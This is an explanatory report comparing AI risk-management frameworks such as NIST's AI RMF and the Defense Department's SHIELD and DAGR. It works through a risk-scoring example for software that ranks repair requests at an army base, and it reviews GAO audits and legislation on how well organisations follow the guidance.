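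The taxonomy includes leaks of confidential business information, which an auditor can test for, but treats copyright and patents as outside what an audit of a system can measure. It refers users to another framework on those subjects rather than claiming a weak match. That seems right, because a user who sees a match may not look any further.

Eticas judged its own coverage in this check, and another reader might have counted fewer direct matches. The check could also find only those missing risks that were on NIST's list. NIST's twelve risks do not include AI welfare, for instance, so the check could not have shown whether Eticas had overlooked it.

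The Eticas taxonomy treats the three groups much as other frameworks do. It has a public category for transparency and none for testing. Only an internal version has a category that includes over-reliance and the loss of meaningful human control, because Eticas has not finished working out how to assess it.

### The case for adding catastrophic risks

While NIST was still drafting its framework, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) argued that organisations should also consider events that could severely harm society. Barrett and colleagues thought assessors would usually focus on common events and on consequences for the organisation, and so miss rare disasters that affect everyone.

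One of their main concerns is correlated failure, in which many systems fail together. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance a year of losing its scan system for a week because of a faulty update. If the hospitals use 100 unrelated systems, the chance that ten or more lose them in the same year is less than one in ten million. If they all use the same system and receive the same updates, there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 lose it at once. Each hospital would record a risk of 1% in either case, so none of their assessments would reveal the risk of simultaneous failure.

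Risk also depends on the period assessed. An event with a 1% chance each year has about a 26% chance within 30 years, so assessors who look only one year ahead could dismiss a disaster that is fairly likely over the life of a hospital. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend asking whether any answer would change over a longer period.

They adapted a scale that NIST already used for information security, which rates impacts from "very low" to "very high". To help assessors recognise the top levels, they added several warning signs:

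- a fault could affect several essential services at once
- the same bias could affect a large part of the population
- the system has many high-impact uses besides the intended one
- the system could help to improve the most advanced AI
- the system has a badly specified goal, such as maximising the time people spend on a website.

They also told organisations not to ignore a severe scenario just because nobody can yet measure its probability.

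For most organisations, studying such scenarios would arguably waste time. A bank with a simple loan model, for example, has little reason to study the collapse of essential services. Barrett and colleagues accept that in-depth assessments can cost too much, and suggest a few screening questions to decide which systems need one. They distinguish between a few large general-purpose models, narrower products that companies build on them, and small stand-alone systems. They think the general-purpose models have substantial potential to affect society as a whole.

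Their appeal to self-interest is less convincing. They say that a disaster for society could also hurt the organisation through lost sales, legal claims and a damaged reputation. But a company cannot lose more than it has. If a company worth £1 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing £100 billion of harm, the expected harm to society is £1 billion, while the expected loss to the company is at most £10 million. NIST's definition of risk is a better reason to include such events, because it covers harm to society.

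NIST has addressed part of this argument. In version 1.0 of the AI RMF, it tells organisations to pause work on systems that present catastrophic risks and asks them to consider ways of tracking risks they cannot yet measure. In a revision of their paper a month after the framework's release, Barrett and colleagues welcomed its attention to harm on the scale of society but thought NIST had still treated catastrophes more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance.

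The Generative AI Profile of 2024 goes further by covering help with making weapons and carrying out cyberattacks, and it partly serves as the profile for general-purpose AI that Barrett and colleagues had proposed. But none of its twelve headings is about a system that pursues the wrong goal. Correlated failure has no heading either, although the profile covers homogenisation and problems with suppliers' components, which are related to it. The profile for critical infrastructure that NIST outlined in April 2026 would be a natural place to deal with the hospitals' problem.

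### Proposed categories for AI agents

The false tip would clearly fit a category for AI agents. Eticas has one, which includes real-world actions and their unintended consequences. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found that the AI RMF matched this category only weakly and that the Generative AI Profile did not match it at all. They attribute this to timing, because agents came into use over about eighteen months, while regulators and standards bodies take years to agree on a text.

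Other organisations have tried to fill the gap. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has produced a profile that applies the AI RMF to agents. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, has a list of ten risks for applications that use agents. Auditors can already use both documents, but they don't have NIST's authority.

The gap may be smaller than the Eticas map suggests. The map shows no match for its agent category in the MIT repository, but the repository has a subdomain called "multi-agent risks", which covers systems that conflict, collude or set off failures in one another. Another reviewer might have marked that as at least a partial match.

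A category for agents also overlaps with the others, because "agents" is a kind of system while "privacy" is a kind of risk. An agent that leaks a customer's address belongs under both. The overlap may be worth accepting for a few years if it makes people consider what an agent could do without permission. A tidier solution would be to keep the existing risks and ask how each one changes when the system can act without waiting for approval. For privacy, the bank would ask whether its agent could email the address to someone, as well as whether its chatbot could reveal it.

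### Short lists and long ones

Defenders of short lists usually argue that people will use them. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say that the MIT repository's many entries overwhelm anyone planning an audit, while the OECD's list of five principles is too coarse. Their own list has 70 risks, of which their audits typically cover about 10 to 30. They draw on experience with more than 50 AI systems but provide no figures on how often organisations use or abandon lists of different lengths. They also sell audits that use their list.

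Arithmetic partly supports them. At five minutes a risk, an assessor would need about 144 hours to consider all 1,725 entries in the MIT database, many of which repeat one another. The 70 risks in the Eticas taxonomy would take about six hours.

Eticas sensibly splits a risk in two when assessing it would take two different methods, and merges risks that auditors would always test together. By that rule, three groups are too few. Under opacity alone, an assessor has to check whether a supplier's records are complete and whether a model's explanations are true, which take very different methods.

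Users don't have to read a long list of risks in full. They can filter the MIT database by cause or domain, and IBM offers software in which a language model selects the risks most relevant to a described use. The software saves time, but a user who sees only the selected risks cannot tell whether the model has left out an important one.

A bank could combine the two approaches by asking about opacity, testing and oversight at every review, and going through the MIT repository's 24 subdomains once a year or whenever it finds a new use for a system. At ten minutes each, the subdomains would take four hours.

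## How does an organisation turn risk categories into an assessment?

A heading such as "safe" or "operational" shows a manager where to look for risks. The manager still has to find the particular risks, judge how serious they are and decide what to do about them. NIST and the Defense Department have each published a procedure for this.

To see how the procedures work, suppose an army base with 400 trucks wants to buy software to rank drivers' repair requests. On a busy day, 50 requests arrive and the mechanics can handle 40, so the ten ranked lowest would wait for a quieter day, perhaps a week later. If the software ranks a request about failing brakes that low, the truck could go out again before a mechanic has looked at it.

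### NIST's four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions, which contain 72 recommended outcomes.

| Function | Purpose | What the base might do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies, assign responsibilities and train staff | Name the officer who answers for the software |
| Map | Describe the system's purpose, setting, users and possible effects | Work out what could happen if a dangerous fault ranks low |
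| Measure | Assess the risks found under Map and track them | Test how often dangerous faults rank low |
| Manage | Decide whether to proceed, treat the worst risks first and plan for incidents | Have someone read the low-ranked requests every day |

The Govern function applies throughout. NIST expects most organisations to go on to Map and then to Measure or Manage, but allows any order. It says the outcomes are not a checklist, and an organisation with few staff may choose only some of them.

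By the end of Map, an organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. NIST recommends considering alternatives without AI, and the base may find that it doesn't need AI. Drivers could tick a box if the fault affects the brakes, steering or tyres. If a clerk can put those requests first, the base might cancel the purchase before spending anything on tests.

If the base goes ahead, it decides again under Manage, this time with test results. It then has four options for each serious risk:

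- mitigate it, for example by adding a second check
- transfer it, for example by making the supplier pay for any damage, although this would not protect a driver
- avoid it, by keeping brake requests out of the software
- accept it, and document the risk that remains.

Under NIST's framework, an organisation can record its choices in a profile based on its requirements, resources and tolerance for risk in a specific setting. The base's profile for truck repairs might give a lot of space to human oversight and little to privacy, because repair requests contain little personal information. A profile for a recruiting office on the same base would need more on privacy and fairness. A written profile also lets a reviewer see which outcomes the base left out and ask why.

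### Why NIST sets no acceptable level of risk

NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. It regards this tolerance as highly dependent on the use, the law and the organisation's priorities, and it does not set a limit on how many requests can be badly ranked. Ranking 2% of urgent requests too low might be acceptable if they concern office printers but unacceptable if they concern brakes.

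NIST tells organisations to look first for risk limits in existing regulations and in the rules of their sector or profession, and to define a "reasonable" risk tolerance where there are none. It acknowledges that a risk-management framework may not be ready to use where people cannot yet settle what is tolerable. NIST says organisations should stop work on systems that carry catastrophic risks, are already causing severe harm or are about to cause significant harm.

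This flexibility allows an organisation to look at its test results and then choose a risk tolerance that they meet. NIST places risk tolerance under Map, which usually comes before any measurement, but the framework is voluntary, so organisations don't have to follow that order. The base's commander could guard against fitting the tolerance to the results by signing a limit before the tests begin. A sensible starting point for that limit is the error rate of the clerk who now sorts the requests. If the clerk ranks 2% of the dangerous requests too low, software with the same error rate would be no worse.

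Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) complain in *CORTEX* that NIST's AI RMF has no scoring method, so an organisation cannot use it to tell whether a chatbot that makes things up is more dangerous than a recommendation system whose performance is drifting. The Defense Department provides a scoring method in DAGR.

### SHIELD and its statements of concern

The department's broader procedure is SHIELD, the assessment in its Responsible AI Toolkit. DoD's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* describes six steps:

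- Set Foundations: find the laws, policies and ethical principles that apply, along with possible harms and opportunities, and list the issues to track.
- Hone Operationalizations: turn each issue into something the project can check. "Dangerous faults must rank high" might become "every request about brakes must be among the first 40".
- Improve & Innovate: reduce the risks, and look for improvements beyond the minimum.
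- Evaluate Progress: measure how far the project has dealt with each issue.
- Log for Traceability: make sure the records are in order, and share what the project has learned.
- Detect via Continuous Monitoring: watch for a decline in performance once the system is in use.

Projects use the same list of issues in all six steps. Each entry is a "statement of concern", which may be only a sentence or two long. The base might write: "The software may rank a dangerous fault too low if the driver describes it in unusual words." CDAO tells projects to add an estimate of the impact and likelihood, a way of setting and updating the priority, and options for reducing the risk. A statement can also describe an opportunity, such as using the requests to spot a faulty batch of tyres before any burst.

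Statements of concern are more useful than categories for assigning work. Someone can be assigned to find out whether unusual wording changes a ranking, but "testing" in general is too broad for anyone to take charge of. The toolkit also assigns roles for each task. Johnson and Hanna (2024), in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, define the "responsible" person as whoever does the work and the "accountable" person as whoever gives final approval.

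The toolkit labels some questions as "gates" and recommends settling them before a project moves to the next stage. However, projects sometimes have to choose a gate's measures and thresholds themselves, so the base's commander would face much the same decision as under the NIST framework. A shorter version of the assessment contains only the most essential questions. In a later presentation, *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, Johnson calls this version the "Rapid Deployment Toolkit".

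The toolkit is voluntary, but Directive 3000.09 requires weapons projects to show that they have plans for following the department's ethical principles, and a completed assessment could serve as evidence. The web version does not store answers, according to the DoD instructions, so a project has to export and keep its own copy if an inspector is to have anything to check.

### How DAGR scores a risk

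SHIELD users can use DAGR to estimate how serious each risk is. They first define what counts as a minor, modest, major or extreme consequence. They then place the likelihood of the event in one of four bands and read a score from a matrix.

In the example from the Department of Defense, a likely event with extreme consequences scores 12. After the project takes measures against it, the event becomes very unlikely but its consequences stay extreme, and the score falls to 4. Both values fit a simple rule, in which each scale runs from 1 to 4 and the score is the product of the two ranks:

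likely (3) × extreme (4) = 12

very unlikely (1) × extreme (4) = 4

This table applies the rule to every combination. DAGR's example gives only the 12 for a likely, extreme event and the 4 for a very unlikely, extreme one. The rest are inferred.

| Likelihood | Minor (1) | Modest (2) | Major (3) | Extreme (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely, about 0–20% (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Unlikely, about 21–50% (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
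| Likely, about 51–80% (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Very likely, about 81–100% (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

Assessors score each risk before and after treatment. The score after treatment is the residual risk. They then add the scores within each of the six STOPES factors. In DAGR's example, a system has three technological risks with scores of 1, 3 and 3, so its technological sum is 7.

One AI system may also depend on another. The base might have a second program that orders spare parts according to the repair rankings. Assessors express the strength of the dependency as a percentage and pass on that share of each factor sum. With a 30% dependency, a social sum of 7 in the first system adds 2.1 to the social sum of the second:

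7 × 0.30 = 2.1

If each system depends on the other, assessors do this in both directions, and the two percentages can differ. DAGR's example uses 30% one way and 70% the other.

The decision-maker sets the limits. DAGR's sample limits require every risk to score below 6, each factor sum to be below 30 and "zero risk of human and environmental harm". If a system exceeds the limits, the project should refer the decision to use it to someone more senior. The department says DAGR's questions are not go/no-go criteria, and a good score does not replace the separate authorisation a system needs before it can operate.

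Neither the software nor the clerk could literally meet the condition of zero harm, because a truck can injure someone however the base sorts its repair requests. If the commander drops that condition as unrealistic, the decision depends on the scores.

### What the scores can hide

A 1% chance and a 19% chance that the software will cause a fatal accident this year both count as "very unlikely", so both score 4 and fall within the sample limit. A drop in score from 12 to 4 could mean that the likelihood fell from 51% to 20%, a reduction of about three-fifths, or from 80% to 1%, a reduction of nearly 99%. At the edge of a band, one percentage point can determine whether the decision goes to a more senior officer, because an extreme event scores 4 at 20% and 8 at 21%.

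The sums depend on how finely the assessors divide the risks. Suppose they record a 10% chance of an accident caused by a badly ranked request, which scores 4. If they split it into a 5% chance of a brake failure and a 5% chance of a steering failure, each part still scores 4, so the total becomes 8 although the trucks are no more dangerous. A factor with seven such risks has a sum of 28 and passes, but splitting one of them raises the sum to 32 and the factor fails. A team that finds more risks because it is careful therefore tends to get a worse result than a less careful team.

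Splitting can also make a system look safer. An extreme event with a 25% likelihood scores 8, which is over the limit for a single risk. If an assessor divides it into two independent events of about 13% each, each scores 4 and passes. A project team that wanted approval could split its large risks to get under the first limit and merge its small ones to get under the second.

The inferred matrix can give an extreme event the same score as a minor one. A very unlikely fatal crash scores 4, as does an almost certain minor annoyance, such as a driver having to type a request twice, though nobody at the base would consider these equally important.

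Risk analysts knew about such problems long before DAGR. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed the mathematics of matrices in general. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose the base calls a loss of £100,000 to £1 million "major" and anything above that "extreme":

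| Event | Score | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of losing £10 million | 1 × 4 = 4 | £2 million |
| 55% chance of losing £100,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | £55,000 |

The event with the lower score has an average loss about 36 times as large. Cox showed that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when more frequent events are less severe. The repair software may well fit this pattern, because it would make many trivial mistakes and very few deadly ones.

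This fault also occurs outside DAGR. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example in which a matrix from a US military safety standard ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order. Johnson's presentation lists a mapping to a later edition of that standard as one of the toolkit's features.

Cox also warned that two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk, because the bands need interpretation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a related complaint that tests of AI models often grade harm from 1 to 5 or from A to F without justifying the grades. DAGR's instruction to define the consequences first should help. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) goes further by providing a workbook of standard scales and reference examples. The base could do the same on one page, for instance by defining "major"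 as an injury that needs hospital treatment.

The percentage for dependencies is the hardest input to interpret because DAGR does not define what a 30% dependency means. It could be the share of spare-parts orders that use the rankings, or the chance that a bad ranking leads to a bad order. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which is about keeping important business services running, avoids percentages and asks what would happen if the AI component failed. The organisation might be able to switch to another supplier, fall back on a slower method or have no alternative at all. The base could answer that question quickly, because a clerk can order parts by hand, so a failure would delay repairs but not stop them.

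### The case for rough scores

Defenders of matrices can reply that nobody should treat the scores as measurements. DAGR calls its use of the matrix a qualitative assessment and says its purpose is to promote thought about risk. If a mechanic rates a brake failure "likely" and the supplier rates it "very unlikely", the disagreement is useful regardless of the scores, because they will have to explain their reasons.

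*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) strongly recommends risk matrices to companies building the most advanced AI, because they are easy to use and allow comparison between different kinds of risk. It concedes that a rating depends on how finely people describe a risk, and that two risks in the lowest category do not add up to one risk in the next category.

*AI Harmonics* (2025) defends ranked scales because the "distance" between a psychological, a financial and a physical harm may have no meaningful size. People may agree that a broken leg is worse than a lost day's pay without agreeing on how much worse, and a ranked scale requires only the order.

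These arguments support the bands better than the sums. Ranks, like finishing places in a race, show order but not the size of the gaps. Multiplying and adding them treats the gaps as equal, which is the assumption that *AI Harmonics* is designed to avoid. The base could reasonably use DAGR's bands to sort 40 risks into those that need attention this week and those that can wait, but it should not refuse or approve the software because a total came to 32 or 28.

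Some schemes add a third number for how easily people would notice a problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews one company's method, which multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability" to give a score from 1 to 64. Including observability is attractive because opacity, poor testing and poor oversight all make problems harder to notice. However, the review gave the company 0% for defining its method precisely, since it was unclear how the company arrived at each part of the score. A third number can also count a weakness twice. For example, if nobody reads the low-ranked requests, an accident is more likely, so the likelihood number should already reflect that weakness.

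### Calculating with probabilities

The main alternative is to estimate probabilities and combine them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for cyberattacks. It estimates the risk without AI, then how AI changes each factor, using AI models' test results as indicators. It puts the estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it. Repeated random sampling then produces a range of possible results instead of a single score.

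The base could make a much simpler version for its trucks. Suppose that:

- drivers send in 250 requests a year about dangerous faults
- the software ranks 2% of them, or 5 a year, too low
- half of the trucks that nobody catches go out before their repair
- one in ten of those trucks has a serious accident.

Without a further check, the expected number of accidents is 5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 a year. If accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e<sup>−0.25</sup>, or about 22%. The base can reduce this risk by having a mechanic read the low-ranked requests every day.

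| Daily check of low-ranked requests | Dangerous requests missed in a year | Chance of an accident in a year | DAGR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 22% | 8 |
| Catches 20% of them | 4 | 18% | 4 |
| Catches 80% of them | 1 | 5% | 4 |

A poor check and a good one get the same DAGR score, and both bring the risk within the sample limit, although the calculation shows that the poor check barely helps.

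It also shows which estimates matter. The accident rate of one in ten is a guess. If the true rate could be between one in 50 and one in five, the 5% in the last row could be between about 1% and 10%. The base should therefore check its accident records before debating the software's error rate.

An organisation can update an estimate with new evidence. Suppose the engineers estimate a 2% error rate, about as confidently as if they had seen one bad ranking in 50 requests. If the software then ranks another 200 dangerous requests correctly, a standard Bayesian calculation adds these to the original 50 and lowers the estimate to one in 250, or 0.4%.

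Such models take more work than a matrix. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, but says that a sound one for risk thresholds needs many variables and that few people have explored using these networks to manage AI risk. The inputs can also be biased. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that an expert may overestimate a risk after a recent, well-publicised failure. A result of 4.9% may be based on the same guess as a rating of "very unlikely", even though it looks more exact.

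*CORTEX* combines the two approaches. Muhammad and colleagues start with likelihood and impact, and use an exponential formula to reflect aversion to severe outcomes. They then adjust for factors such as governance and technical exposure, and simulate how the score might vary. This could distinguish a fatal crash from a request that has to be retyped, but it still produces one composite score. A commander who saw only that score would not know whether to fix the software or the daily check.

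For most organisations, a sensible compromise is to sort all risks into rough bands and calculate probabilities only for the few that could kill someone or cause a very large loss. At the base, that would mean calculating a probability for dangerous faults but not for retyped requests.

### One system, three concerns

The base can now write a statement of concern for each of the three groups. The software shows which words in a request most affected the request's rank. It was trained on three years of requests about diesel trucks, but the base will soon receive electric ones. The maintenance commander is accountable for all three decisions and signs the stopping conditions before the tests begin.

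| | Opacity | Testing | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | The displayed words may not be the real reason for a rank, so mechanics could trust a bad ranking | The software may rank dangerous faults in electric trucks too low | Nobody may notice a dangerous request near the bottom of the list until the truck fails |
| Evidence sought | Delete the displayed words from 100 old requests, and see whether the rank changes more than when other words go | Rank 150 dangerous requests about electric trucks and 150 about diesel ones, from bases that already use both | Slip 20 invented dangerous requests into the bottom ten over two weeks, and see whether the daily check finds them |
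| Person responsible | A data scientist who does not work for the supplier | A test specialist from another unit | The workshop's shift supervisor |
| Deployment stops if | The explanation fails for more than 10 of the 100 requests | Any of the 300 requests falls outside the first 40 | Any invented request is still unnoticed at the end of the day |

The opacity test checks whether the explanations are true, which a mechanic cannot judge by reading them. The software might display "brakes feel soft" as its explanation when the rank depends on the name of the driver's unit, because that unit's past requests were rarely urgent. If so, deleting "brakes feel soft" from the request would barely change the rank.

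The other two conditions come from the accident calculation, which assumed that the software ranks no more than 2% of dangerous requests too low and that the daily check misses no more than 20% of those. If the software ranks all 150 requests about electric trucks correctly, the base can be 95% confident that the software's error rate for such requests is below about 2%. If the mechanics find all 20 invented requests, the base can be equally confident that they miss fewer than about 14%. The mechanics may be more alert during a trial, though, so the supervisor should keep adding an occasional invented request afterwards.

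The supervisor also needs to be able to move a request up the list and switch the software off. With the software off, the workshop would go back to using the clerk, and the base should try that arrangement for a day before relying on it.

Suppose the explanations fail for only 4 of the 100 requests, the mechanics find all 20 invented ones, and all the diesel requests rank correctly, but the software ranks 3 of the 150 electric-truck requests too low. That is exactly the 2% that the calculation allowed for, but with only 150 requests, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. The condition was that any failure would stop deployment, so the commander should not deploy the software as planned.

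The commander could still approve a narrower use, in which the software ranks requests about diesel trucks and the clerk sorts the rest. The supplier could retrain the software on more faults from electric trucks, but the test specialist would then need 150 new requests, because the supplier might have used the old ones in training. If the commander still wanted to use the software for every truck, a more senior officer would have to decide under DAGR's rule, and would see the three failures along with the score of 4.

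## Do organisations follow the guidance, and does it change their decisions?

Some organisations have adopted AI risk guidance, but auditors have found that they follow it unevenly, and no published study appears to show that it has reduced harm. Adopting guidance doesn't ensure that staff use it, and even staff who follow it exactly may not reduce harm if the cause is something their checks don't cover.

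The most detailed evidence comes from GAO's report of 14 October 2026, which is mainly about whether the Defense Department has carried out its own guidance.

### GAO's survey of ten defence projects

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. They were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025 and that GAO's summaries of the cases were current through March 2026.

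GAO did not sort its results into opacity, testing and oversight, so the groups in this table are an interpretation.

| Group | What the ten respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Opacity | The Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics |
| Testing | Seven said the system's outputs would be monitored continuously after deployment, and three did not know |
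| Oversight by management | Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance, or begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities |
| All three | Four said that no requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI tenets |
| All three | Six had identified operational risks, and four had not |

The tenets are the six priorities that the department set in 2021. A requirement is a formal statement of what a system must do, and suppliers generally build and price systems to meet them. If the requirements for a target-recognition system cover only speed and accuracy, the supplier has little reason to record where the training pictures came from or to provide a way to monitor mistakes. The four respondents may have had no requirements that reflected the tenets, or may have had some without recognising the connection. In either case, the tenets were not guiding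 their work in a way they could describe.

At least two components had an oversight body, or plans for one, but had not yet taken any steps towards the oversight activities in the guidance. The figures cover only organisational oversight, so they do not show whether an operator could notice a bad output and stop the system.

For the four respondents who had identified no operational risks, it seems more likely that nobody had looked than that their systems were unusually safe. DAGR's operational factor is so broad that a careful assessor would find at least a small risk in almost any system.

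Some staff could not easily follow the guidance. The Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where the military does some of its most sensitive work.

### What ten cases can show

The survey's ten cases are too few to estimate how many defence projects turn the tenets into requirements, though they are enough to show that not all do. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher, so the survey covered less than 3% of them.

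GAO warns that its sample of ten cannot show how widely the findings apply. Four of the ten lacked matching requirements, but even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. If the components tended to describe their better-run systems, the rest of the department could be doing worse.

The answers are also self-reports, and some are about future plans. A respondent who says that a system's outputs will be monitored may be describing monitoring that has not been funded. The survey ended five months before the January 2026 strategy, so it cannot show whether the new emphasis on speed has changed what projects do.

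The published figures count bodies, activities and requirements. They don't show how many projects the department stopped, narrowed or redesigned because of an assessment, which would be evidence about whether assessments change decisions. A project's oversight body that approved every proposal would look the same in these counts as one that turned down half of them.

### Fewer people to do the work

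In 2023, the department authorised ten posts for the work of its Responsible AI division, including one for an AI ethicist. In February 2026, only three people were in post, and CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. The department expects its components to carry out the guidance for the 378 uses, but they need somebody to ask when they get stuck.

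The Responsible AI Working Council brings together staff from across the Defense Department, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of the department's components told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during that time. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning about other components' practices while it was building its own governance structure.

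CDAO officials blamed competing work, including the generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on AI risk management. By their account, writing new guidance took time away from helping people use existing guidance. The council has since resumed its meetings, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it must meet, and GAO thinks the council could lapse again.

The department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI has also moved slowly. In April 2026, CDAO records listed 29 of the plan's 64 tasks as unfinished. One of the first tasks the department completed was to have its components designate or hire people to lead on Responsible AI. That was a sensible start, but a component can do this by adding a title to an existing employee's job.

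In May 2025, Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink from 94 people to about 45. He argued that the office had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The office approves test plans for major weapons and reports the results to Congress, while the military services run most of the trials, so the order did not cancel any trials. But if the number of weapons stays the same, each remaining employee has about twice as many to oversee, and less time to notice, for instance, that a test of target-recognition software used only desert photographs.

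The effect on AI is hard to measure from outside, because a weaker test office may find fewer faults, and the fall in reported faults could look like an improvement.

### How the department responded to GAO

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both in an email. GAO still lists the recommendations as open, and EconoTimes reports that the department has set no completion date.

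The department's record on earlier recommendations is mixed. After GAO criticised its AI strategy, the CDAO issued guidance in March 2024 that includes a yearly review of whether the strategy needs updating. GAO accepted that this met the recommendation, so an audit can change at least the department's procedures.

Progress on staffing has been slower. GAO had asked the department for a timeline for defining which jobs count as AI work and identifying who does them. The department partly agreed. In August 2024 it planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out the earlier recommendations on its AI workforce and on collaboration.

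### What Congress now requires

Congress has already made part of this work compulsory. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), an unofficial copy of a section of the defence authorisation act of December 2025, sets out the duties. The department must create a team, led by the head of the CDAO, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The main deadlines are:

- 1 June 2026: set up the team
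- 1 January 2027: choose organisations to lead on different applications of AI
- 1 June 2027: finish the framework
- 1 January 2028: finish assessing every "major" AI system
- 31 December 2030: disband the team, after choosing a successor.

Besides standards and tests, the framework must require documentation of how developers made a model, which could reduce opacity. It must also set time periods for validating models. Congress did not name human supervision as a requirement, but the required compliance with ethical principles could cover it through the "governable" principle.

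It is not publicly clear whether the department met the first deadline. The Secretary of Defense must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps, but the section does not require a public announcement.

The timetable is slower than the department's plans for adopting new models. Under Hegseth's 30-day target, a commercial model released in January 2027 could be in use by February, about four months before the framework is due and eleven months before the deadline for assessments. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) also point out in *The NDAA* that President Trump's June directive ordered a separate review of AI purchasing within 120 days, and that it is unclear how the department will coordinate the two.

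The definition of a "major" system excludes some important ones because it requires at least 500 users a year within the department, among other conditions. A program that recommends targets to 40 analysts could not qualify, even though one that drafts letters for 5,000 office staff could if it affected a sufficiently important information system. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. They also find terms such as "governance structures" too vague for Congress to judge progress easily, though they accept that detailed standards in a statute could soon be out of date.

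Two other sections of the act protect existing checks. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that one of them, section 1507, bars the secretary from eliminating certain cybersecurity red teams that support operational testing unless he first gives Congress a certification. This restricts further cuts in one kind of testing but does not restore the test office's staff.

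Section 1061 requires the department to tell the defence committees in writing within 30 days whenever it waives the directive on autonomous weapons, and to explain why. These notices will provide evidence about actual decisions, which the survey did not. If the department waived the review for most new autonomous weapons, Congress would know that the rule was having little effect.

### Do civilian organisations use the NIST framework?

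There is no reliable public count of organisations that use the AI RMF. A company can use it without registering or telling anyone. Dhiman calls it widely adopted and says US agencies and buyers increasingly treat it as an expected baseline, but this comes from a study of documents rather than a survey of organisations.

Companies that sell compliance software or advice also publish adoption figures. These are a poor guide because a seller's customers and contacts are more likely than other companies to be interested in frameworks. If a seller surveys 1,000 companies, 200 reply and 120 of those say they use the AI RMF, the seller could report 60% adoption. Adoption among the 1,000 could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the 800 that didn't reply use it, to 92%, if all of them do.

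Even an accurate survey would need a definition of "use". A company that had worked through all 72 of NIST's recommended outcomes could truthfully answer "yes", and so could one that had only copied the names of the four functions into a policy.

Audits of individual systems are more informative, though they cover few organisations. GAO used 11 practices from its own accountability framework, rather than NIST's, to assess an AI system for detecting personal information at the Department of Homeland Security. *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*, as OrangeSlices AI reproduces it, reports that the department had carried out four of the practices fully, five partly and two not at all.

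The two missing practices were documenting where the system's data came from and assessing whether those data were reliable. The system is more opaque when its data sources are undocumented, and its test results are harder to trust when nobody has assessed the data's reliability. GAO made eight recommendations, so the framework at least helped auditors find specific work left undone.

A wider GAO review found that 20 of 23 civilian agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and that the government had not met all federal AI requirements. GAO made 35 recommendations. The review covered legal and policy requirements in general, so it does not measure how many agencies used the AI RMF.

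### How Colorado gave the framework legal force, and then removed it

A law can give companies a reason to follow voluntary guidance by protecting those that do. Colorado tried this in its AI Act of 2024, which aimed to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems. As Dhiman notes, the act recognised the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which can protect a company even if the accusation against it is true.

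The NIST AI RMF was voluntary, but Colorado gave lenders a legal reason to follow it. A lender that discovered through its own review that its loan model discriminated against older applicants, and fixed the problem, could cite this in its defence if the state sued, provided it was otherwise following a recognised framework such as the AI RMF.

Under this arrangement, it would have been hard to determine what counted as following the AI RMF, because NIST lets organisations choose among its outcomes. A court might have had to decide whether a lender that pursued 15 of the 72 outcomes deserved the same protection as one that pursued 60.

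Colorado repealed the act in May 2026, before its main duties took effect, so no court had to answer the question. Some companies may have prepared for the act, but it provides no evidence about whether the legal incentive reduced discrimination.

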